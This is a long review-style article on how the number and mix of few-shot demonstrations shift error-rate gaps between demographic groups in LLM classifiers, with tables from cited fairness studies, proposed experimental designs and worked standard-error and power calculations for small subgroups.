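| +0.5 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| +3 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

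The shift of +0.5 widens the FPR gap from 0.15 to 0.19 and narrows the TPR gap from 0.09 to 0.04. A study would therefore find the classifier fairer if it measured only equal opportunity, and less fair if it measured only false positives. The gaps move differently because the shift changes the labels only of people just below the threshold. That range contains a larger share of group B's real negatives but a larger share of group A's real positives, since most of group B's real positives are already above the threshold.

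A shift of +3 nearly closes both gaps because the classifier then labels almost everyone positive. The FPR gap peaks at about 0.20 at a shift of 0.75 before it starts to close.

Bayes' rule can be used to estimate how large a shift the label balance might cause. Suppose a classifier previously treated the labels as equally common but now assumes the balance in its demonstrations. If three of four demonstrations are positive, the odds of a positive label would triple, which adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the log odds. With the distributions above, each point of score is worth two points of log odds, so the score shifts by 0.55.

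A shift toward the positive label might also have caused the extra false positives with five demonstrations in the depression study, though the label balance of those prompts is unknown.

### An experiment on label balance

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tests how label balance affects a model that grades answers. One model answered questions about short videos. A second, Llama 3.1 8B (2024), compared each answer with the reference answer, accepting it if "Yes" had a higher probability than "No" and rejecting it otherwise. The grading prompt contained four example answers, each with its verdict.

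The study used 200 answers from each of two question collections, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. The answers stayed the same, so only the demonstrations could change the verdicts. Two people also graded every answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements (30 in one collection and 28 in the other).

| Acceptances among the four demonstrations | NExT-QA, accepted | False acceptances | False rejections | MSVD-QA, accepted | False acceptances | False rejections |
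|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 64.0% | 31 | 30 |
| 2 (one set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 61.5% | 35 | 39 |
| 2 (another set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 66.0% | 32 | 27 |
| 3 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 83.0% | 52 | 13 |
| Human graders | 56.5% | | | 63.5% | | |

With three acceptances in the prompt, the model accepted 86% of the NExT-QA answers, while the human graders accepted 56.5%. If the human verdicts are correct, the model's TPR was 0.94, compared with 0.63 to 0.73 for the other example sets, and its FPR was 0.76, compared with 0.38 to 0.46. In the calculation above, this is a shift of about one standard deviation. The model distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as it did with the other sets.

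Demonstrations skewed toward rejection did not make the model reject more often. With one acceptance and three rejections, it accepted 58% of the answers, slightly more than with balanced demonstrations. A shift as large as the one toward acceptance would have cut this to about 20%, so the effect of label balance was not symmetric.

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the grading model already tended to accept answers, so demonstrations skewed toward rejection only cancelled that tendency. They did not record the probabilities needed to test this, and their results offer little support for it, because with balanced demonstrations the model accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than the human graders did.

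The effect also depends entirely on one set of four demonstrations, which the authors used for both collections. Without it, the correlation on NExT-QA between the share of acceptances in the prompt and the model's acceptance rate falls from 0.76 to −0.99. That set also had a different mix of question types from the others. The authors argue that question type can't explain a jump of 20 to 30 points, because accuracy differed by only about 9 points between types. But they compared types of test question, which doesn't measure the effect of changing the question types in the demonstrations. Recency bias could also contribute if the sets ended on different verdicts.

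Prompts with a single demonstration give some further support. On the full NExT-QA test, the average acceptance rate was 61.0% when the demonstration was an acceptance and 55.9% when it was a rejection. On MSVD-QA, the rates were 78.4% and 71.0%. But each average covers only two demonstrations, and the paper found differences of up to 18 points between single draws. In these larger tests, the demonstrations could also have changed the answers the model was grading.

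The experiment shows that label balance can cause a large shift, but it didn't compare groups of people, so it doesn't show which groups the errors would affect. That depends partly on which group has more borderline cases. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, found that such cases are the easiest to sway. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered yes-or-no questions either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations on cases where a model had been most uncertain, compared with 0.15 on cases where it had always given the same answer. Five earlier answers had about the same effect as fifty.

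The direction of Temkit's effect is unclear. The paper describes an overall shift toward "no", but under its definition of the bias score, the negative result after mostly "no" answers means that "no" became less common. When Temkit measured two models' probabilities directly, "yes" became more likely whether the previous answers were mostly "yes" or mostly "no".

### When demonstrations link a group to an outcome

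Demonstrations can also affect groups differently because of who appears in them. Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *BiasICL* with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three models from 2024 that read images and text. The models judged whether skin lesions were malignant in photographs of people with light and dark skin. The researchers kept the number of demonstrations constant but made malignant lesions more common in one group's demonstrations than in the other's. The models then predicted malignancy more often for new patients from the group with more malignant examples, with differences between the groups of up to 30 percentage points.

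With chest X-rays of men and women, the largest difference was about 10 points. The models could identify skin type accurately from the photographs but were much worse at identifying sex from the X-rays. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model has to recognise a group to pick up its label balance. That is plausible, but the two tasks also differ in other ways.

There is similar evidence from text. In *DecodingTrust*, the tests on census records included 32-shot prompts that linked sex to income. *DecodingTrust* reports the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap, for 200 test cases in which high earners were equally common among men and women:

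| Share of high earners in the demonstrations, men minus women | GPT-3.5, gap | GPT-4, gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 50 points | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 100 points | 0.20 | 0.34 |

In the last row, every man in the prompt was a high earner and no woman was. That widened the gap sharply for both models, but half that difference in the share of high earners between men and women had almost no effect. Accuracy was also higher in the last row than in the first, by 9 points for GPT-3.5 and 7 for GPT-4.

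Examples in a prompt can affect a group without mentioning it. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which models learned to associate labels with the length of the input. If the depressed people in a prompt happened to give short answers, a model might associate short answers with depression, and false positives would then rise most in the group that tends to give shorter answers.

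Balancing each group's labels doesn't always prevent a gap between groups. Without demonstrations, GPT-4o predicted malignancy at almost the same rate for patients with dark and light skin. When Xu and colleagues added demonstrations in which malignancy was equally common in both groups, it predicted malignancy about 10 percentage points more often for patients with dark skin. Its F1 score rose for those patients and fell for patients with light skin, even when all the demonstrations came from one group. A general shift in scores could explain part of this if the two groups' scores lay at different distances from the threshold. But the test set had only about 13 malignant lesions per group, and Xu and colleagues did not identify a cause.

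### How could an experiment separate the two explanations?

An experimenter could vary the share of positive labels while keeping it equal in both groups, then vary the difference between the groups while keeping the overall share fixed. This design is impossible within a single prompt of one, three or five demonstrations. If three of five demonstrations come from group A and two from group B, the share of positives can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in group A and 0, 1/2 or 1 in group B, so the shares match only if all five have the same label. The same is true if five are split four and one, or if three are split between the groups. Every prompt of these sizes that includes both groups and both labels therefore contains some link between group and outcome.

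Four examples are enough for a balanced prompt, with one positive and one negative from each group. A prompt with more positives than negatives needs at least six if the share of positives is the same in each group.

An experimenter could separate a general shift in predictions from a learned link between group and label by running each prompt twice. The second version would swap the groups named in the demonstrations, so that "man" becomes "woman" and the reverse, and change nothing else. The label balance stays the same, so a general shift should affect the error gap between groups in the same way in both versions, while a learned link should push it in opposite directions. This works for records that state the group, but it would be harder with interviews, where a person's gender or race may show in many small details.

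If the model's probabilities were recorded, the experimenter could run another test by adding demonstrations and then moving the threshold until the overall share of positive labels returned to its original value. If the demonstrations had only added a constant to every score, this would restore the original error rates in both groups. Any remaining change in the gaps between the groups' error rates would need another explanation.

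Submitting a case with no real content would also help. Zhao and colleagues did this by replacing the test review with "N/A". After one negative and one positive demonstration, GPT-3 gave it a 61.8% probability of being positive, so the model favored "positive" even with no review to classify. *Fairness-guided Few-shot Prompting for Large Language Models*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, used the same kind of test to choose demonstrations, and prompts with less bias toward one label tended to be more accurate. "Fairness" in that paper means even treatment of the labels, not of groups of people. An experimenter could adapt the test with cases that state only "a man" or "a woman". A general shift toward one label would change the log odds equally for both, while a learned link between gender and the label would widen the gap between them.

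Some simpler tests would not settle whether the model learns from the demonstrations to treat groups differently. Flipping the labels in the demonstrations reverses any link between group and outcome, but it also makes the labels wrong and can change their balance. *Fair In-Context Learning via Latent Concept Variables* (2024) describes earlier work in which flipped labels made predictions fairer but much less accurate. Deleting the group from every record, as Tenorio and colleagues did with race, also removes the effect of any preference the model had before it saw the demonstrations. Deleting it only from the demonstrations would be more informative, because the model could still treat the groups differently but would have less chance to learn to do so from the prompt.

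## Does it matter more how many examples there are or which ones?

Which examples a prompt includes seems to matter at least as much as how many there are, but no experiment has cleanly separated the two. When researchers doubled the number of examples and kept the same mix of groups and labels, gaps between groups widened in some cases and narrowed in others. Changing the mix while keeping the number fixed had effects at least as large, and so did swapping examples for others of the same kind. Comparisons of one, three and five examples are harder to interpret because the mix has to change whenever the number does.

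### Why one, three and five cannot be balanced

With two labels, the most even splits are 1:0 for one demonstration, 2:1 for three and 3:2 for five. Going from one to five therefore changes the label balance as well as the number of demonstrations, and label balance alone can shift predictions. The majority label may also switch. If the labels are yes, no, no, yes, yes, in that order, the majority label is "yes" after one demonstration, "no" after three and "yes" again after five.

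The same arithmetic applies to groups. The table shows what a prompt can contain with two groups and two labels, which make four combinations.

| k | Most even split | What the prompt can contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1:0 | One group with one label |
| 2 | 1:1 | Both groups and both labels, but each group has a different label |
| 3 | 2:1 | Three of the four combinations |
| 4 | 2:2 | All four combinations, once each |
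| 5 | 3:2 | All four combinations, one of them twice |
| 8 | 4:4 | All four combinations, twice each |

Two demonstrations can be balanced by both label and gender and still mislead the model. If one is a qualified woman and the other an unqualified man, gender predicts the label perfectly. Eight demonstrations allow an uneven label balance that is the same in both groups, such as one positive and three negatives from each, which is useful when positives are rare in practice.

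A balanced prompt needs more examples when there are more groups or labels to cover. The depression study compared two genders and three racial or ethnic groups. With two labels, that makes twelve combinations, so a fully balanced prompt would need at least twelve interviews. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) sorts citations in research papers into six categories by purpose. Three examples would leave half the categories without one, so the experiment also includes a six-example prompt that covers them all.

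A prompt with only one label can distort the results badly. Dikaios and colleagues found that the label of a single demonstration significantly affected accuracy for most of their five models. *In-Context Fixation* tested a more extreme version on six small models, which in one task read short descriptions and answered "dog" or "cat". When all eight demonstrations were labelled "cat", the models got at most 12% of the dog descriptions right, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B got none right with all eight labelled "cat", but 42% when one was labelled "dog". A one-shot prompt also has only one label, though a single example may have a weaker effect than eight. The six models had also not been trained to follow instructions. In a version of Llama 3.2 3B that had been, a conversational format reduced the effect to 18 percentage points.

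### Changing who appears in eight examples

Hu, Liu and Du (2024), in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, kept the number of demonstrations at eight and changed who appeared in them. Their main experiment asked GPT-3.5-turbo to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The 512 test cases contained equal numbers of men and women and of high and low earners, or 128 people in each combination. The researchers compared three strategies, with five draws of each:

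- a balanced prompt, with two people from each combination of gender and income;
- eight women, half of them high earners;
- eight women who all had the same income label. (One passage in the paper makes them low earners, and the appendix makes them high earners.)

The equalized odds gap in the next table is the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap between women and men.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap, average | Equalized odds gap, range over draws |
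|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.686 | 0.223 | 0.320 | |
| Balanced | 0.731 | 0.169 | 0.188 | 0.180–0.203 |
| Women, both labels | 0.733 | 0.158 | 0.186 | 0.164–0.234 |
| Women, one label | 0.723 | 0.156 | 0.191 | 0.156–0.234 |

Adding eight demonstrations of any kind affected the equalized odds gap much more than the choice between strategies did. The average gaps for the three strategies differ by at most 0.005, while two draws with the same strategy could differ by 0.078. The gap therefore does not support Hu and colleagues' conclusion that giving priority to the minority group, here women, makes the model fairer. Their conclusion fits better with another of the paper's measures, which divides women's rates by men's and takes the lower of the TPR and FPR ratios. This ratio averaged 0.37 for the balanced prompts, 0.42 for women with both labels and 0.47 for women with one label. The paper's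 averages are also less precise than they look, because its "standard errors" are the standard deviation divided by 5, the number of draws, instead of by the square root of 5. The correct values are about 2.2 times as large.

The best mix also differed between models. With four demonstrations on the same task, Claude 3 Haiku had a smaller equalized odds gap with only women in the prompt (0.16) than with both genders (0.20). Claude 3 Sonnet had a larger gap with only women (0.17) than with both genders (0.11). Sonnet's gap was smallest, at 0.07, with no demonstrations.

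A further test gives clearer evidence that composition can matter. Hu and colleagues changed only the stated gender in a set of eight examples, all women with balanced labels, to male. The equalized odds gap rose from 0.16 to 0.27. The model wrongly labelled 40 of the 128 low-earning men as high earners, up from 34, but 6 of the 128 low-earning women, down from 13. A uniform shift toward one label cannot explain this result, because it would have moved both numbers in the same direction. The reverse change, from eight men to eight women, narrowed the gap from 0.26 to 0.21. Each result comes from a single set of examples.

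### Doubling the number with the same mix

Hu and colleagues also compared four demonstrations with eight while keeping the mix the same. For this comparison, they grouped similar records and took candidates from near the centre of each group, rather than picking people at random. They then tested sets of these candidates on 60 validation cases. Candidates from sets that did well on both accuracy and fairness became more likely to be chosen again.

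| Demonstrations | Accuracy, k = 4 | Accuracy, k = 8 | Equalized odds gap, k = 4 | Equalized odds gap, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both genders, both labels | 0.766 | 0.734 | 0.203 | 0.141 |
| Men, both labels | 0.750 | 0.736 | 0.156 | 0.195 |
| Women, both labels | 0.766 | 0.779 | 0.117 | 0.109 |
| Women, one label | 0.754 | 0.750 | 0.172 | 0.180 |
| Women, the other label | 0.758 | 0.775 | 0.125 | 0.133 |

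Doubling the number of demonstrations narrowed the gap for two of the five mixes and widened it for three, with an average change of 0.025, ignoring direction. Two different mixes with the same number of demonstrations differed by 0.044 on average, so the mix appears to matter more than the number. But each cell in the table comes from one set of demonstrations. In the earlier experiment, two random draws with the same number and mix (eight women, balanced labels) also differed by 0.033 on average. Much of the apparent effect of number or mix could therefore come from the particular people in the prompt.

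The search results show how much the choice of people can matter. With eight women and balanced labels, the set found by the search had a gap of 0.109 and an accuracy of 0.779, while random sets averaged a gap of 0.186 and an accuracy of 0.733.

In Tenorio and colleagues' results for three small Gemma models, going from four to eight demonstrations changed the racial gap by about 0.03 on average, and switching from random to balanced demonstrations changed it by about as much. Which demonstrations were used mattered more for accuracy than how many. Balanced demonstrations gave higher accuracy than random ones in all six comparisons, by an average of 7 percentage points, while doubling the number of demonstrations lowered accuracy in four of six.

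### Choosing examples that resemble the case

Demonstrations can also be chosen separately for each person being classified. In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024; conference proceedings 2025) selected the most similar records from people of the same gender. They set the share of positive labels separately for women's and men's prompts. Each share could take six values from 10% to 100%, giving 36 combinations. The labels were the model's own zero-shot predictions, because the method is meant for users without labelled data. They do not state the number of demonstrations, but a share of exactly 10% requires a multiple of ten.

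Raising the share of positive labels in women's prompts made the model give women positive labels more often, and eventually more often than men. The paper measures demographic parity as the lower group's rate of positive predictions divided by the higher group's, so 1 is perfect parity. On the census data, a well-chosen pair of shares raised this ratio from 0.36 to 0.93 for Mistral 7B, while accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.80. For Llama 3 8B, the parity ratio rose from 0.78 to 0.94, but the corresponding ratio for equalized odds fell from 0.90 to 0.77. These parity ratios are probably too high, because the researchers chose which pairs to report by measuring parity on the test set and requiring a ratio of at least 0.90.

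When Cherepanova and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3 8B with random demonstrations, parity was lower and varied more between runs, and changing the share of positive labels had no clear effect on how often the model gave positive labels. For this model, label balance mattered mainly when the demonstrations resembled the case. In real decisions, the method could give two applicants with otherwise identical records different labels because of their gender, since women and men get different prompts.

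*SMITE* (Chhikara, Ghosh and Chakraborty, 2025) also retrieves similar people of the same sex, but it classifies 20 people in one prompt. For each person, it puts the most similar labelled record into a small validation set and uses the second most similar as a demonstration. It then adds one demonstration per round, for whichever person's demonstrations do worst on the validation set. After ten rounds, it keeps the set of demonstrations with the lowest combined error, which weights wrong labels and the demographic parity gap equally. The next table averages the results for four models (Llama 3 70B, Mixtral, Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-4o-mini) on the census data and on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending among criminal defendants.

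| Demonstrations | Census, accuracy | Census, demographic parity gap | COMPAS, accuracy | COMPAS, demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Random | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Most similar | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| SMITE | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.19 |

On the census data, adding random demonstrations reduced the gap by 0.03, and choosing them with SMITE reduced it by a further 0.08. On COMPAS the order was reversed, with 0.08 from adding random demonstrations and 0.04 from choosing them better. The number was not held constant, though. SMITE starts with 20 demonstrations and can end with up to 29, and the paper's description of the random baseline gives no number. (The largest improvement the paper highlights, a fall in Llama's combined error from 0.246 to 0.148 on the census data, is an arithmetic slip. Its own formula gives 0.195.)

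### Does the pattern carry over to medical images?

Research on medical images comes closest to separating the effect of the number of examples from the effect of their composition. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues added examples while keeping the share of positive cases in both groups equal to the share in the test set. For skin lesions that share was 25%, so a prompt with equal numbers of images from both groups can match it exactly only if the total is a multiple of eight.

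For skin lesions, adding demonstrations produced the 10-point difference between patients with dark and light skin described earlier in GPT-4o, but slightly narrowed Gemini 1.5 Pro's initial difference of about 20 points. On chest X-rays, neither model's predictions differed much between men and women, whatever the number of demonstrations. Changing the mix of demonstrations while keeping their number fixed had a larger effect, up to 30 points for skin lesions, although that is the largest effect across a series of increasingly lopsided prompts. Each experiment used about 100 test images and three runs.

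*Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* tested a method that balances the demonstrations by label and by one demographic attribute. The task was to detect glaucoma in eye images from 1,000 patients, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B with eight demonstrations. The largest difference in accuracy between groups, averaged over gender, race and ethnicity, was 5.8 percentage points with the balanced method and 6.1 with random selection. The balanced method had smaller differences for gender and ethnicity but a larger one for race (7.1 points against 5.6).

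The paper also compares four demonstrations with eight, and reports that the racial gap under the balanced method fell from 7.4 points to 4.2. This drop is probably the result of a labelling error, because the balanced method's row for eight demonstrations repeats the figures that the main results table gives for a different method, selection by similarity. If the main table is right, the racial gap barely changed, from 7.4 points to 7.1.

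### Conventional methods and balanced test sets

In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li and colleagues question whether choosing demonstrations is a good way to make predictions fair. They compared eight prompt-based methods, including those of Hu, Liu and Du, with eight conventional methods, which adjust an ordinary classifier's training data, training process or predictions. They mainly used GPT-4o-mini, put 16 demonstrations in every few-shot prompt, and averaged results over three runs. The six tasks come from the census data, COMPAS and a dataset on credit-card default.

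On average, the conventional methods' gaps were 48.3% smaller for demographic parity, 59.6% smaller for the TPR and 51.6% smaller for the average of the TPR and FPR gaps. Their accuracy was 11.1% higher in relative terms, and their balanced accuracy, reported as macro-averaged recall, was 4.6% higher. Much of the difference in TPR gaps comes from one task, COMPAS by race, where the average gap was 0.49 with prompts and 0.09 with conventional methods. Without that task, the TPR reduction would be about 35%. Li and colleagues also tried four stronger models, including GPT-5, on the census tasks alone, and the conventional methods were still significantly better in 46 of 56 comparisons.

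The study also shows how the mix of examples affects the TPR gap when their number stays at 16. In this table, "disadvantaged" means the group the researchers treat as unprivileged in each dataset, and the favourable label is the outcome people want.

| Task | No demonstrations | Random | Balanced | Disadvantaged group, both labels | Disadvantaged group, all favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
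| Census, sex | 0.179 | 0.079 | 0.096 | 0.076 | 0.057 |
| Census, race | 0.161 | 0.076 | 0.091 | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.149 | 0.196 | 0.026 | 0.055 | 0.158 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.778 | 0.524 | 0.675 | 0.631 | 0.684 |
| Credit, sex | 0.194 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.096 |
| Credit, age | 0.023 | 0.087 | 0.070 | 0.076 | 0.091 |

No mix of demonstrations gave the smallest gap between groups on every task. Demonstrations that all came from the disadvantaged group and all had the favourable label gave the smallest gap on both census tasks, but the largest of any few-shot prompt on three others. Balanced demonstrations gave the smallest gap on COMPAS by sex and on credit by age. Much of this research used the census data, and advice based on that data alone may not hold for other datasets.

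Li and colleagues argue that earlier studies found encouraging results because they used test sets with equal numbers from each group and label. To check this, they ran the prompt-based methods on 512 balanced census cases and on 512 drawn at random. The gaps between groups were 36.2% to 138.4% larger on the random cases than on the balanced ones, which means that balancing reduced the gaps by 27% to 58%. The paper's introduction instead says that balanced test sets can improve fairness by 36.2% to 138.4%, but a gap cannot shrink by more than 100%.

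The objection is strongest for demographic parity, whose gap more than doubled. In the census data, a larger share of men than women are high earners, so even a perfect classifier would have a gap on a random test set but none on a balanced one.

A group's TPR depends only on its real positives, so changing how many people of each kind are in the test set should not change it on average, provided that the people are chosen at random within each combination. The average TPR gap by sex was slightly smaller on the random test sets than on the balanced ones (0.080 against 0.086), but the gap by race was more than twice as large (0.162 against 0.076). A random sample contains few high earners from the smaller racial group, and chance errors among a few people can create a large apparent gap. Some of the increase by race may therefore be noise, in which case the balanced test sets gave the better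 estimate. Hu, Liu and Du do not appear to have published a reply.

### How could an experiment keep the mix fixed?

Comparisons of four and eight demonstrations suggest that composition matters at least as much as number. These are the closest comparisons in this research, none of which tests one, three and five demonstrations with the composition held fixed. Composition probably matters most in short prompts, because each demonstration is a larger share of the set. Switching one label changes the share of positives by 100 percentage points with one demonstration, 33 with three, 20 with five and 12.5 with eight. In *Seeing the Unseen*, the differences between ways of selecting demonstrations for a two-label task narrowed from about 32 demonstrations onward.

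A cleaner experiment would use 4, 8 and 16 demonstrations, with one, two and four people from each combination of group and label. Each longer prompt should contain the shorter one and place the new demonstrations before the old ones, so that every prompt ends the same way. The instructions should also stay the same. The experimenter should choose people at random within each combination, because selecting them by similarity changes more than the number of demonstrations. *Beyond the Vote* (2026) notes that in its own comparison, balancing the labels of similar records also changes which records appear and how similar they are. If real positives are rare, the experimenter can compare 8 and 16 demonstrations with positives kept at 25% in each group, following Xu and colleagues' advice to match the real rates both overall and within groups.

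Another version of the eight-shot prompt could contain the same four demonstrations twice. This would increase the number of demonstrations and the length of the prompt without adding information. If it changed the error rates as much as using eight different people did, the information about the four additional people would not be the cause.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) uses much of this design to study accuracy with images. It compares prompts with 0 to 32 demonstrations, using ten fixed sets for each number, the same instructions throughout, and balanced labels whenever possible. It does not compare groups of people, and its one-shot prompts have the same limit as other one-shot prompts.

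For one, three and five demonstrations, an experimenter can balance the average but not the individual prompt. This takes four prompts at each number:

| k | The four prompts |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each contains a different one of the four combinations |
| 3 | Each leaves out a different combination |
| 5 | Each contains all four combinations and a second person from a different one |

Across the four prompts, every combination appears equally often and half of the labels are positive, regardless of the number of examples. Averaging the results would cancel the effect of label balance only if a majority of positive labels shifted predictions as far as a majority of negative ones, which was not the case in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment. Readers therefore need the results for each prompt as well as the average. Differences between the four prompts at the same number of examples would show the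 effect of composition, and changes in their average from one to three to five examples would show the effect of number, although any such asymmetry could also affect the average.

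## How precisely can an error-rate gap be measured in a small group?

The gap can be measured only roughly in a small group. A group's TPR depends only on its real positives, and many datasets contain few of them. In the depression study, the gap of 0.07 between 23 depressed women and 19 depressed men has a margin of error of about 0.25 in either direction. Detecting a 5-point gap reliably would take more than a thousand positives in each group. Small samples also make gaps look larger than they are, because researchers usually report absolute values, so chance differences in opposite directions can't cancel out.

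### The standard error of a gap

Suppose a group has n real positives and the classifier has a chance p of finding each one. Counting each person as 1 if found and 0 if missed gives a variable with variance p(1 − p). The TPR is the average over n people, and averaging divides the variance by n. Its standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate in a very large number of similar people, is the square root:

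SE(TPR) = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Two groups contain different people, so their errors are independent and their variances add up:

SE(gap) = √(p₁(1 − p₁) / n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) / n₂)

In the one-shot, unguided setting of Junias and colleagues, with TPRs of 0.81 for women and 0.74 for men, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.81 × 0.19 / 23 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 19) = √(0.0067 + 0.0101) = 0.13

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.25, on either side of the estimated gap, from −0.18 to 0.32. The data are therefore consistent with a model that is much better at detecting depression in women or one that is clearly better at detecting it in men. The published gap falls from 0.07 with one demonstration to 0.02 with five, a small change compared with the width of the interval.

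The FPR gap is measured more precisely than the TPR gap because most participants were not depressed. With 39 women and 63 men without depression (the smaller of the two possible counts), the FPRs of 0.23 and 0.36 differ by 0.13, with a standard error of 0.09. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.31, so the gap could still be zero.

These standard errors are upper bounds, because the published rates are averages over 20 trials. The TPR in a single trial depends on which people are in the sample and how the model happens to label them. Averaging removes most of the variation from labeling but none of the variation from sampling. If the model gave each person the same label in every trial, the standard error would stay at 0.13. If every depressed person had the same chance of being correctly identified, independently in each trial, it would fall to about 0.03.

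The paper's t-tests, which treat the trials as the sample, give t = 1.87 for the TPR gap, implying a standard error of about 0.04. This standard error measures how much the average gap would vary if the same people were classified again with new demonstrations. It leaves out the variation from interviewing different people. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for the 0.10 gap in balanced accuracy, but the gap's margin of error for new people could be as large as 0.15.

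### Groups of three

With three depressed Hispanic participants, the TPR in one trial can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If one of them is used as a demonstration in the prompt, two are left to test, and the TPR can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. An average over 20 trials can fall between these values, but it is still based on the same three people.

Some groups are too small to show a disparity unless it is extreme. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates this limit for demographic parity, and the same reasoning applies to the TPR. Suppose a model finds 75% of positives overall, and one group has only three positives. If the model were equally accurate on that group's positives, it would miss all three with probability 0.25³, or 1.6%, and at least two with probability 16%. At the usual 5% threshold, only missing all three would count as evidence that the model treats the group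 worse. No result could show that the model treats the group better, because it would find all three 42% of the time by chance.

### How many positives does a comparison need?

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference that really exists. For 80% power at the 5% threshold, the true gap d has to be about 2.80 standard errors wide (1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the power). If both rates are close to p and the groups are equal in size, the number of positives needed in each group is

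n = 2.80² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

At p = 0.75, this gives about 1,180 positives per group for a gap of 0.05 and about 290 for a gap of 0.10, since halving the gap quadruples the number of positives needed. At the study's rates of depression, finding 1,180 positives in each group would require interviewing about 3,200 women, 5,100 men, or 11,000 Hispanic people.

The table uses the same formula to show what gaps some of the studies described earlier could detect. It assumes a TPR of 0.75 for every study to make them comparable, so its first row differs slightly from the calculation above.

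| Comparison | Real positives per group | 95% margin of error | Gap detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, women and men | 23 and 19 | ±0.26 | 0.38 |
| Census income by gender (Hu, Liu and Du) | 128 | ±0.11 | 0.15 |
| Census income by race (Tenorio and colleagues) | 250 | ±0.08 | 0.11 |
| One occupation in Bias in Bios (Aguirre and colleagues) | 500 | ±0.05 | 0.08 |
| Needed for a 5-point gap | 1,180 | ±0.03 | 0.05 |

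If the true gap in the depression data were 0.07, a study of that size would detect it only about 8% of the time. The census studies could detect the largest gaps they reported, but not differences of two or three points between prompts.

In an experiment in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a planted gap of 15 points reached significance in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 people and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends publishing each subgroup's raw gap with its size, a confidence interval and the smallest gap the study could have detected. A subgroup without a significant gap counts as unresolved, not as fairly treated. If there is reason to suspect harm in a group too small to test, the paper suggests looking at other evidence, such as which features the classifier uses and how people apply its decisions.

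These calculations can easily count the wrong people. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, has 78 subgroups with a median of 308 patients, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, has 30. Its power table gives a 15% chance of detecting a gap of 0.05 with 1,000 patients per group, but lists 0.046 as the smallest detectable gap at that sample size. These figures contradict each other. They would be consistent if about 9% of the patients were actual positives and the detectable-gap column counted all patients as positives. In that case, the audit's true detectable gaps are about three times as large as the table shows.

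### Why small samples exaggerate gaps

Suppose two groups have two positives each, and the model has a 50% chance of finding any of them. The true gap is zero. Each group's measured TPR is 0 with probability 1/4, 0.5 with probability 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/4. The two rates are equal with probability 3/8, differ by 0.5 with probability 1/2 and differ by 1 with probability 1/8. The average absolute gap is therefore

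0.5 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/8 = 0.375

If the researcher always subtracted the second group's rate from the first's and kept the sign, the positive and negative differences would average out to zero. Taking the absolute value makes them all positive.

When the true gap is zero, the absolute measured gap in larger samples averages about 0.80 standard errors. If GPT-4o-mini had the same TPR of 0.78 for women and men, the absolute gap in a single trial with 23 women and 19 men would average about 0.10. The published gap, averaged over trials, is 0.07.

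The exaggeration grows with the number of groups, because studies that compare more than two groups often report the gap between the highest and lowest rates. The next table gives the average gap that chance alone would produce if the true TPR were 0.75 in every group.

| Positives in each group | Two groups | Three groups | Five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
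| 100 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Reporting the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap has a similar effect. If both gaps have the same standard error and their true values are zero, the larger one averages 1.13 standard errors, compared with 0.80 for either gap alone.

The chance gap can distort comparisons between shot counts even when the test set stays the same, because it shrinks as rates approach 0 or 1 and p(1 − p) gets smaller. With 20 positives in each of two groups, raising both true TPRs from 0.75 to 0.90 would lower the average measured gap from 0.11 to 0.07. Demonstrations that made the model label more people positive could therefore make it seem fairer, although the true gap was zero both times.

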